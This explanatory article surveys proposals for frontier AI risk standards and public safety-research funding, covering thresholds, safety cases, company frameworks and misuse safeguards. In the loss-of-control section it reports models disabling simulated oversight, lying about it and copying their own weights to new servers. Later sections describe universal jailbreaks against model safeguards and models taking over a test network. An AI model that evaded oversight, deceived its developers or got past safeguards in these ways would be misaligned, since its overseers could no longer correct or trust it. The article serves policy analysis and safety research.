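# Risk mitigation standards for frontier AI and public funding of safety research

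## What are the two proposals, and what problem are they meant to solve?

Risk mitigation standards and public funding of safety research are two policies for reducing the gravest risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The standards would require companies that build the most powerful AI models to look for dangerous abilities in each model and keep the resulting risk within agreed limits. Public funding would pay researchers in universities, companies or government laboratories to find better ways to direct and stop these models. A government can adopt either policy alone, but many people who want one also want the other.

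Both policies focus on two dangers: people using AI to cause mass harm, and AI systems escaping human control. They mostly leave bias, copyright, job losses and other everyday effects of AI to other laws.

### Frontier AI and its two gravest risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and planning a holiday. Claude Mythos Preview, from the American company Anthropic, was a frontier model in the first half of 2026, but newer models had overtaken it by December. The abilities of frontier models also spread over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the best models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the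 best closed ones. A duty that covers only frontier models therefore gives people time to prepare defences, but cannot permanently stop an ability from spreading.

Catastrophic misuse means people using an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on infrastructure. A person with little scientific training who wants to spread a disease, for instance, might get the missing expertise from a chatbot. Most developers that publish safety policies watch for roughly this case, according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Their usual test is whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. They make this comparison because a model that only repeats a library book adds little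 danger. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Those results do not show that the models would help, and they reflect the limits of the tests as well as the strength of the models.

Loss of control means an AI system acting against its developers' or users' intentions in ways they cannot correct or stop. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, to maintain its servers. The agent copies itself to computers elsewhere and keeps running after staff shut down the original. Researchers have seen parts of this behaviour in the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then gave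 false accounts of what they had done. In another experiment, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the model copied them to new servers.

Experts disagree sharply about how serious the risk of losing control of AI is. Some think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the problem first. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but at levels too low for a real loss of control. That judgement may already be out of date, because by July Casper and Mindermann were calling abilities and behaviour that undermine control a major practical challenge for safety testing.

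The phrase "loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing group Apollo Research, compared the definitions in use and sorted a dozen scenarios by how much harm each would do and how hard it would be to halt. They proposed three grades: "deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, "bounded" loss of control covers great damage that they can contain only with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control covers permanent outcomes such as extinction. Anyone who writes a rule has to choose among these. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 lists first, in its definition, a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which on a literal reading includes much ordinary faulty software. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, unlike several research definitions, does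 not imply that the loss is irreversible.

### Standards, company policies and laws

A risk mitigation standard is a shared, checkable statement of what a developer must do to reduce a named risk. A company safety framework is narrower. It is a developer's own published policy, which links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards the developer promises. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model, such as a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The company writes its framework, interprets it and can rewrite it. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues found that the documents differ in the risks they cover, the thresholds they set for danger and what happens when a model crosses them. Two developers could each keep every promise and still release models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Under a common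 standard, an outsider could hold both to the same requirements.

A law differs from both because the state enforces it. Standards often start out voluntary and become law later. In the United States, for instance, a private association publishes the National Electrical Code but has no power to punish anyone. Once a state or city adopts the code, an electrician there who ignores it is breaking the law.

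AI standards can gain legal weight in several ways. A legislature can copy the text into a statute, or set a broad duty and accept compliance with the standard as evidence that a company has met it. The EU has taken roughly the second approach. Its AI Act sets duties, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to fulfil them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their own frameworks and follow them, so their promises have legal force but can differ between companies. Without legislation, a government department can write a standard into its purchasing contracts, and a court in a negligence case may consider the standard when deciding what a careful developer would have done.

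### Controllability, alignment and security

Controllability is the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system. Alignment means making the system pursue what its developers or users intend. In a self-driving car, alignment concerns whether the car heads where the passenger wants to go, and controllability concerns whether the brake pedal works. Either can exist without the other. A model may behave well in every test but run where nobody can interrupt it, and a badly aligned model may run on a sealed computer where its operators can switch it off.

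Writers do not always distinguish control from alignment. Casper and Mindermann do, defining control as monitoring a finished system and intervening where needed, and alignment as building or modifying a system to behave as intended. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) treats "controllability" and "alignment" as two names for a single research topic. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, extends "alignment research" to almost anything that increases society's control over powerful AI, including resistance to users who try to talk a model out of its safeguards. A publicly funded grant programme for "alignment" could therefore pay for quite different work depending on whose definition its managers use.

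Model security is a separate matter and concerns whether outsiders can steal the weights or tamper with them. Even if a developer has an aligned model and a reliable off switch, neither helps once a thief has a copy, because the thief can retrain it and run it without the safeguards.

### Why developers might do too little

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-maker. A driver who puts off replacing worn brakes saves money, while pedestrians carry part of the risk. AI developers are in a similar position when a model's worst failures would hurt people who never bought the product. Bengio and colleagues add that a company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and that the law on who pays for AI harms remains unclear. A standard addresses this competitive pressure by placing the same burden on every firm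 it covers.

A public good is something that many people can use at once and that is hard to withhold from those who do not pay. Street lighting is the usual example. Everyone on the street benefits, so each household would rather someone else paid for it. Similarly, every AI developer could use a published method for detecting deception in AI models, including developers that contributed nothing, and its inventor would collect only a small part of its value. The basic case for a subsidy is that companies would otherwise tend to produce too little of this research.

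Both arguments apply to only some safety work. Casper and Mindermann count customers' worries about reliability and security among the main obstacles to selling AI agents, so developers have a strong reason to fix those faults at their own expense. The case for intervention is strongest where the harm is rare and enormous, the victims are outsiders, and buyers could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

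### Why the two policies come as a pair

Standards require developers to make AI safe, and research gives them ways to do so. How much each contributes depends on the risk. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, Casper and Mindermann consider the science comparatively mature. They say the main constraints are standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. They also say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. More research would have done little to prevent those incidents, because the developers lacked sufficient incentive to use the methods they already had.

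For loss of control, by contrast, the shortage is of technical methods. In older safety-critical industries, engineers often have to show that a system meets a numerical reliability target. Bengio and colleagues explain that computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about AI models, partly because they often cannot trace why a model produced a given output. Developers have also begun to use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and how to verify the supervisors is still a research question. If a law required proof of control today, nobody would know how to produce it. Regulators would then have to block the models or accept weak evidence, and I expect the pressure on them would favour accepting it.

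Fox separates the two proposals for tactical reasons. In March 2025, when he saw little political appetite for regulation, he argued that governments should increase research funding first because it costs little and divides the parties less. He thought even failed research would be useful, since policymakers would learn that the problem may be insoluble. Funding alone would still leave companies free to ignore the results.

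### From lists of ideas to signed pledges, 2023–2024

Both policies appear in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), an early and influential list from April 2023. It sets out measures that Muehlhauser thought would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. He worked at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and sat on Anthropic's board, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He wanted the United States to license the development of frontier models, impose strict security requirements and require safety tests, some by an independent auditor. He also wanted public funding for certain kinds of research on alignment, the inner workings of models and ways to test them, and for research on defending computer systems.

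He warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them might turn out to do harm. Research funding, he wrote, could speed up AI capabilities more than safety if the government described the fundable topics too loosely. When safety research ends up making AI more powerful, the effect is called capability spillover.

The British government's *Emerging processes* paper, published on 27 October 2023, describes nine practices for a very small number of leading developers. They include testing models, protecting model weights, auditing training data, and safety research by the companies themselves. The first practice, "responsible capability scaling", has had the most influence on later standards. A developer decides in advance what level of risk it will not accept, commits to particular safeguards at each level, and prepares to pause if those safeguards are not ready.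 After applying the safeguards, it assesses the risk that remains, called residual risk. The government stressed that it was not mandating any of these practices.

Days later, on 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and made a non-binding commitment to pursue national safety policies and an international research network. A separate UK government statement on testing gave governments responsibility for setting standards and a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models.

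That role depended on developers' voluntary cooperation, which soon fell short. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests models or audits compliance.

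At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made more detailed promises. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework and define thresholds beyond which a severe risk becomes intolerable. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Many companies express these thresholds as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

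That last promise is very strong on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds, with outside advice "as appropriate", and judged for itself whether a model had crossed them. The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), quoted two experts who treated the pledges as a first step towards law. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the developer xAI, said that they helped lay the foundation for it.

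Governments also made promises at Seoul, where twenty-seven nations agreed to work towards shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024). In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together on AI safety research.

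By December 2026, California and the European Union had made part of the first policy law by placing duties on frontier developers, though much of what companies did about catastrophic risk still depended on their own frameworks. The second policy existed on a modest scale, through programmes such as the Alignment Project, a research fund that UK AISI leads. In July, Casper and Mindermann had reported that investment in AI capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts and called for more research funding from both governments and companies.

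## How does a standard turn a risk into a requirement?

A usable standard breaks a goal such as "keep catastrophic risk low" into steps that an inspector can check. The developer identifies a route to harm, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the estimate with a threshold. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and collects evidence that they work. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the developer adds more safeguards or holds the model back.

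The aviation, nuclear power and medical device industries have used versions of this process for decades. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a general version, ISO 31000. A companion guide on safety defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. AI companies have adopted some of these steps and skipped others. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a survey from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, goes through the process stage by stage and lists what remains unsolved.

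### Finding a route to harm and estimating it

A route to harm is a causal account of who does what with a model and how people get hurt. In an example from Ziosi and colleagues, a moderately resourced gang uses AI to harvest email addresses, write malware and compose convincing phishing messages, then holds small businesses' data to ransom. The AI reduces the skill and time needed at each step, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. Once these steps are written down, testers can measure each one and engineers can try to block it.

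Engineers have structured ways to find such stories. In a hazard and operability study, a team takes each part of a system and asks what would happen if something were missing, or if there were more or less of it than the design intends. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts from the bad outcome and works back to possible causes. These methods suit machines with limited uses better than a general-purpose model with millions of uses. Past accidents are also a poor guide, because they don't include catastrophes that haven't happened yet, and many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which favour events that drew public attention.

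The next step is to estimate the size of the risk. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which trace an unwanted event back to its root causes, and event trees, which follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. Researchers have begun to do something similar for AI. In one method the Oxford survey describes, they split a scenario into a sequence of events, estimate how the scenario would unfold without AI, use benchmark scores as rough proxies for the AI's contribution at each step, and combine the results. They have applied this method to nine cybersecurity scenarios.

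Cybersecurity risks are relatively easy to estimate. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the same Oxford group, point out that the field has a long record of attacks and established channels for reporting them. They also expect AI to cause minor cyber harms before major ones, which would give forecasters a chance to correct their estimates. Loss of control has no such record, and its possible outcomes vary enormously. Estimates of such risks may have to rest on expert judgement.

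### Three kinds of threshold

Some industries set the threshold on harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those two figures should usually be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable. This kind of threshold directly limits the harm people care about and lets a regulator compare very different hazards. But someone has to estimate the probability, and for an event without precedent the estimate may be little better than a guess.

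Frontier AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are easier to apply because a tester can give a model a set of tasks and score the results. But the score measures only what the model did in the test, not how many people would try to misuse it, how well their targets are defended or whether the safeguards would hold. Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools or prompts may later improve the same model's performance. Tests can also miss a model with a "jagged" profile, weak at most tasks but strong at a dangerous one. Ziosi and colleagues object that a capability threshold mainly captures whether harm is possible, which makes it hard to work out how strong a safeguard needs to be.

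A third option is training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can estimate this before training starts, when no model exists to test. Compute also predicts general ability fairly well, so Caputo and colleagues suggest using it, along with data and model design, to make a first forecast of risk. The developer could then protect the weights from the first day of training. But compute is a crude proxy for danger. It works less well for models that specialise in fields such as biology, and it doesn't measure safeguards or the ability that newer models gain by doing more calculation while they answer.

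The three measures therefore suit different purposes. Compute can help decide which models deserve scrutiny, and both the EU and California use it in roughly this way. Companies have also used it to schedule tests. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full reassessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements made after training. Capability tests can then trigger precautions and a closer look. For the final decision about acceptable risk, Caputo and colleagues prefer estimates of harm. If those estimates would be too uncertain, they would use a set of representative scenarios, and they would use capabilities alone only if scenarios also fail.

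### Risk tiers and the responses attached to them

A risk tier is a category of expected harm with responses fixed in advance. Caputo and colleagues offer "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable" as possible labels. Likelihood and severity together determine the tier. In their illustration, a regulator might accept an 85% chance of a fairly trivial harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the trivial harm or a 5% chance of the serious one. Setting the tiers early matters because a company that has just spent heavily on training a model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risks tolerable.

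A model's tier can change. Caputo and colleagues propose classifying a model before, during and after training, and again after release, because a new way around its safeguards can make an old model more dangerous. They also propose a safety buffer, a margin that pushes borderline cases into the higher tier and grows with the uncertainty of the measurement and the severity of the harm. The EU's code of practice requires such a margin, but Ziosi and colleagues find that company frameworks often lack one.

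A regulator can attach safeguards to a tier in two ways. The first is to set a risk budget and let the developer choose any combination of measures that keeps the risk within it. This rewards companies for finding cheaper protection, but it works only if somebody can measure how much each safeguard reduces risk. The second is to require particular safeguards whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think this may be better while the science is young, or where regulators do not trust companies to balance cost against safety, and they suggest security against theft of model weights as a candidate. A mixed system seems sensible for now, with regulators requiring a minimum set of safeguards and developers choosing any further measures.

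Established safety standards also rank designing a hazard out above adding guards, and guards above warnings, because guards can fail and people ignore warnings. For AI, keeping dangerous material out of the training data comes closest to designing the hazard out, while a filter on a chatbot is a guard.

Caputo and colleagues argue that governments and public deliberation, rather than AI companies, should set the limits on how much risk society accepts.

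### An invented example

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, that 1% of them succeed with a model's help and 0.2% would succeed without it, and that each success kills 1,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 a year with the model (100 × 1% × 1,000) and 200 without it (100 × 0.2% × 1,000), so the model adds 800 expected deaths a year.

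Suppose a model without safeguards would add 800 expected deaths a year, and a standard allows at most 100. The developer may release the model only if its safeguard removes at least 87.5% of the added risk. A safeguard that removes 95% leaves 40 expected deaths a year and passes, while one that removes 80% leaves 160 and fails.

The verdict looks precise, but it depends on guesses. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

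| Changed input | Added deaths a year, no safeguard | Left by an 80% safeguard | Left by a 95% safeguard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 800 | 160 | 40 |
| 300 people attempt the attack | 2,400 | 480 | 120 |
| 0.5% succeed with the model | 300 | 60 | 15 |
| 0.5% succeed without the model | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Each success kills 100 | 80 | 16 | 4 |
| Each success kills 5,000 | 4,000 | 800 | 200 |

The model passes with no safeguard if the attack kills 100 people, but fails even with the better safeguard if it kills 5,000. Errors can also compound. Halving the number of attempts, the success rate with the model and the deaths per attack cuts the added toll to 75, while doubling all three raises it to 7,200, which is 96 times as high. For a kind of attack that has never happened, an expert could easily be wrong by a factor of two on each estimate.

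A capability test would help estimate only one part of this calculation, the rise in the success rate from 0.2% to 1%. Intelligence agencies are better placed than AI companies to estimate how many people would try, and Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply such information.

Forty expected deaths a year means one extra successful attack about every 25 years, with 1,000 dead, rather than 40 deaths every year. A limit of 100 would allow one such attack every ten years. People might reasonably want a stricter limit for rare disasters than for the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents.

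The choice of baseline can matter more than any other input. The figure of 800 is a marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what would exist without it. Suppose a rival has already released an unprotected model that lets 1% of attackers succeed. Against that baseline, a second unprotected model adds no risk and passes, even though 1,000 people are expected to die each year. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. If each company compares its model with the last release, total risk can rise while every model passes. A standard would need to fix the baseline and also track absolute risk.

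### Evidence that the safeguards work

In the example, the difference between 80% and 95% decides whether the developer can release the model, so the developer needs evidence for the figure it claims. Laboratory tests are not enough, because the safeguard also has to run wherever the danger is. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months. A coverage gap could change the result in the invented example. If the 95% safeguard covered only 90% of the model's use, and attackers were evenly spread across that use, it would remove 85.5% of the added risk and leave 116 deaths a year, which is over the limit.

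Developers can bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The main claim might be that a model adds fewer than 100 expected deaths a year. Supporting claims, each backed by test results or other evidence, would address the number of attackers, how much the model helps them, the share of traffic the safeguard covers and how hard it is to evade. A reviewer who doubts the conclusion can then identify which part of the argument is weak.

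Safety cases come from industries with mature and fairly predictable machinery, and Ziosi and colleagues question whether they suit AI. Safety cases are less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a danger that its writers never considered, and a long, well-organised document may reassure people more than it should.

Anthropic has tried something close to a safety case. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that the company's models would take misaligned actions leading towards a catastrophe to be very low but not fully negligible. It was published with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In February 2026 another Anthropic report argued that catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. This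 time METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the rigour of the overall argument. METR's criticism does not show that the risk was high, but it does show why outside review is useful when the same company has built the models, written the argument and approved it.

### How company frameworks compare with established practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build their frameworks around capability thresholds, but they attach different things to them.

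The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers four kinds of danger: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the original 2023 policy tied required safeguards to levels of capability. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls too rigid for future models. It recommends instead that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophe will not become significantly more likely, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if rivals ignore them.

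Parts of Anthropic's policy bring it closer to established risk management. The company must report every three to six months on the absolute risk left after safeguards and say whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and an oversight trust must approve the report. But the policy sets no numerical limit on harm, and in ordinary cases the chief executive and one other officer decide whether the argument is strong enough.

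Outsiders struggle to interpret even a candid report if it has no numbers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. A reader cannot tell from these labels whether the risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.

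OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could create unprecedented ones. The framework tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model that reaches High in any of these areas must have security controls. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, it must also have safeguards against misuse before outside release. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the company had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capability when it published this version.

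That gap soon mattered in practice. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it described the evidence as preliminary and discussed strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Anthropic had met a similar problem in February, when it found that ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it wanted. A standard therefore also has to state what a developer must do when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the cautious rule is to treat the threshold as crossed.

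Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework sets "Critical Capability Levels". To define them, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities each would require. It then sets "early warning" tests to alert it before a model reaches one of these levels. If a model reaches one, an internal governance body must find the safety case adequate before general release.

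*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these three companies' 2025 frameworks, along with those of Microsoft and Meta, with international standards. It finds that the companies name specific dangers and triggers, and that some provide for incident reporting and outside testing, which general standards rarely cover in detail. The international standards are abstract, and ISO reviews them only every five years, which is a long time in AI. But the companies often leave out how they define risk, why they put a threshold where they did, and what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper recommends combining the companies' concrete triggers with the standards' more systematic process.

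### Unsolved problems and the case for stating a number

The 2026 Oxford survey sorts open problems by whether they persist because scientists disagree, because AI fits badly with established risk management, or because organisations fail to apply broadly accepted methods. It attributes none of the ten problems at the planning stage, where an organisation sets its goals and limits, to a lack of scientific consensus, compared with five of the eleven at the analysis stage, where the organisation measures the risk. More research would therefore help with measurement, but governments and companies can start deciding how much risk is acceptable without waiting for it.

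Most frameworks treat each risk separately, so a model might stay just below the limits for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control and still pose an unacceptable risk overall. These risks are hard to add together because the harms don't fit easily on one scale, and Ziosi and colleagues find no agreed way to do it.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a harsher criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its pessimism about advanced AI, though the series gives its authors' own views. They reviewed five company frameworks, the newest from March 2025, and argued that each company lists the dangers it can foresee, tests for those and then proceeds as if the list were complete. A model may have a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, hide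 an ability during the test, or reveal it only when somebody later finds the right technique. None of the frameworks, they wrote, included a process for estimating the probability of these failures.

The clearest example Collman and colleagues give is Anthropic's treatment of persuasion. In its 2025 policy, the company acknowledged that highly persuasive AI might be dangerous but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was not well enough understood. In the same document, the company promised to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no substantial threat. Collman and colleagues reply that not understanding a danger is no evidence that it is small. They are right, and the point applies to any standard that consists only of a list of tests.

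A company that releases a model has judged the risk acceptable, whether or not it writes down a number. A rough estimate lets other people see that judgement and dispute it, even if the company cannot calculate the probabilities. In the invented example, a critic could accept the success rates but challenge the number of attackers. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish an estimate of total risk and the residual risk they would accept, "even if that number is itself a guess", and to revise it as they learn more. They cite NASA, which often publishes its estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure.

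Ziosi and colleagues warn that a single risk score can hide uncertainty and create false precision. A developer that needs a figure below 100 could also get one by slightly biasing a few inputs, as the fall from 800 to 75 in the example shows. A standard could limit both problems by requiring developers to report a range, explain each input, and have outsiders supply some of the inputs. If the range straddled the limit, the developer would have to add safeguards or gather better evidence before release.

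Collman and colleagues also want an estimate for dangers that nobody has imagined, but reviewers would have nothing to check it against. A generous safety margin is probably better, because regulators can enforce it without knowing what it protects against.

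## What would a standard against catastrophic misuse require?

A developer whose model could help someone cause mass harm has to stop that person without turning away the doctors, chemists and network engineers who ask similar questions. The difficulty varies by field, so a misuse standard needs different requirements for biology, chemistry and computer security.

### How AI could help an attacker

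In biology, a model mostly gives advice and a person still has to do the laboratory work, but the advice can make a real difference. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, non-experts who used frontier models to plan an experiment with a virus had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan as people who had only the internet. A feasible plan is still far from a weapon, but the institute also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help.

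Chemical weapons raise a similar worry about expertise, but they do not spread from person to person, and an attacker needs large amounts of ingredients. Controls on the sale of those ingredients give some protection even when a model's safeguards fail.

A model can carry out a cyberattack itself. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy, which Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes. The institute built a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks, around a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It secured the network and did not deliberately leave a way in. Each model started with a network connection but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems.

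| OpenAI model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier range, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

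The conditions favoured the models. UK AISI had switched off their safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Some Windows protections were off, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, a setup error also gave the models "more access to internal systems" than the testers intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

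*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, reports clearer limits in a separate test of attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the top "elite" category.

For a standard, Zero Energy mainly shows how much capability the safeguards must keep from attackers. Someone who got past them could launch a capable attack for a few hundred dollars, although a real target might have staff ready to stop it.

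### Five families of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups the measures that leading developers use or study into five families.

One way to prevent catastrophic misuse is to keep a dangerous ability out of the model, usually by removing certain material from the training data. This could work even against someone who steals the model. But the research that might help a person alter a dangerous virus also helps scientists design vaccines. A model can also sometimes work out the missing knowledge from harmless sources, or a user can supply it. Researchers have tried to make models forget things after training, but a little further training may bring the knowledge back. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers rely more on safeguards that operate once a model is in use.

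Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, by showing them examples and rewarding suitable answers. This stops people who simply ask, but the knowledge stays in the model, and an unusual prompt may still get the model to reveal it. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but an attacker who fails can often try again. Too much refusal training also makes a model start to decline ordinary medical questions.

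Detection systems can catch misuse that refusal training misses. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks questions and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. A probe uses less computing power and checks the model's internal activity for warning patterns, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new model. Staff can review doubtful cases, but this is slow and somewhat reduces users' privacy. With all these systems, reducing the number of missed attacks tends to increase false alarms.

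Access controls determine who can use a model and what the model can reach. A developer might verify users' identities, release a model to a few customers first, or require a person to approve risky actions. These controls help most when the same request is legitimate from one person and dangerous from another. They fail when a vetted user has bad intentions or someone steals a vetted user's account.

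Finally, developers can help other people defend themselves. They can warn governments about new threats, give security teams tools for finding software flaws, and support firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA. Testing wastewater for new diseases helps regardless of which model an attacker used, or whether they used one at all. But an AI company cannot run a country's disease surveillance, so a standard could only require it to contribute.

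Developers usually combine several of these measures, and the benefit depends on whether they fail together. In a hypothetical example, if refusal training stops 90% of dangerous requests and a classifier stops 90% of the rest, 1% get through. But if every request that gets past the refusal training also gets past the classifier, 10% get through. A standard should therefore require developers to test the whole system as well as each part.

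### How well the safeguards have held up

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, but finding one had become much harder. In a comparison of two leading models released six months apart, its experts defeated the earlier model's safeguards in 10 minutes with a publicly known technique. The later model took them more than seven hours and required a new technique.

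Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. Basic techniques got past the safeguards of some other recent models, and testers often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A common standard would therefore improve safeguards most at the companies that have made the least effort.

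Results from 2026 follow no single trend. In February, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of human work no longer fully measure what an attack requires. In April, the institute's experts defeated GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after about six hours, Digital Today reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final version, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

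Anthropic had a better result in June with Claude Fable 5, a powerful model that it released to the public with strong safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak. This total can't be compared directly with UK AISI's six hours for GPT-5.5, because those six hours were the time a specialist team took to succeed.

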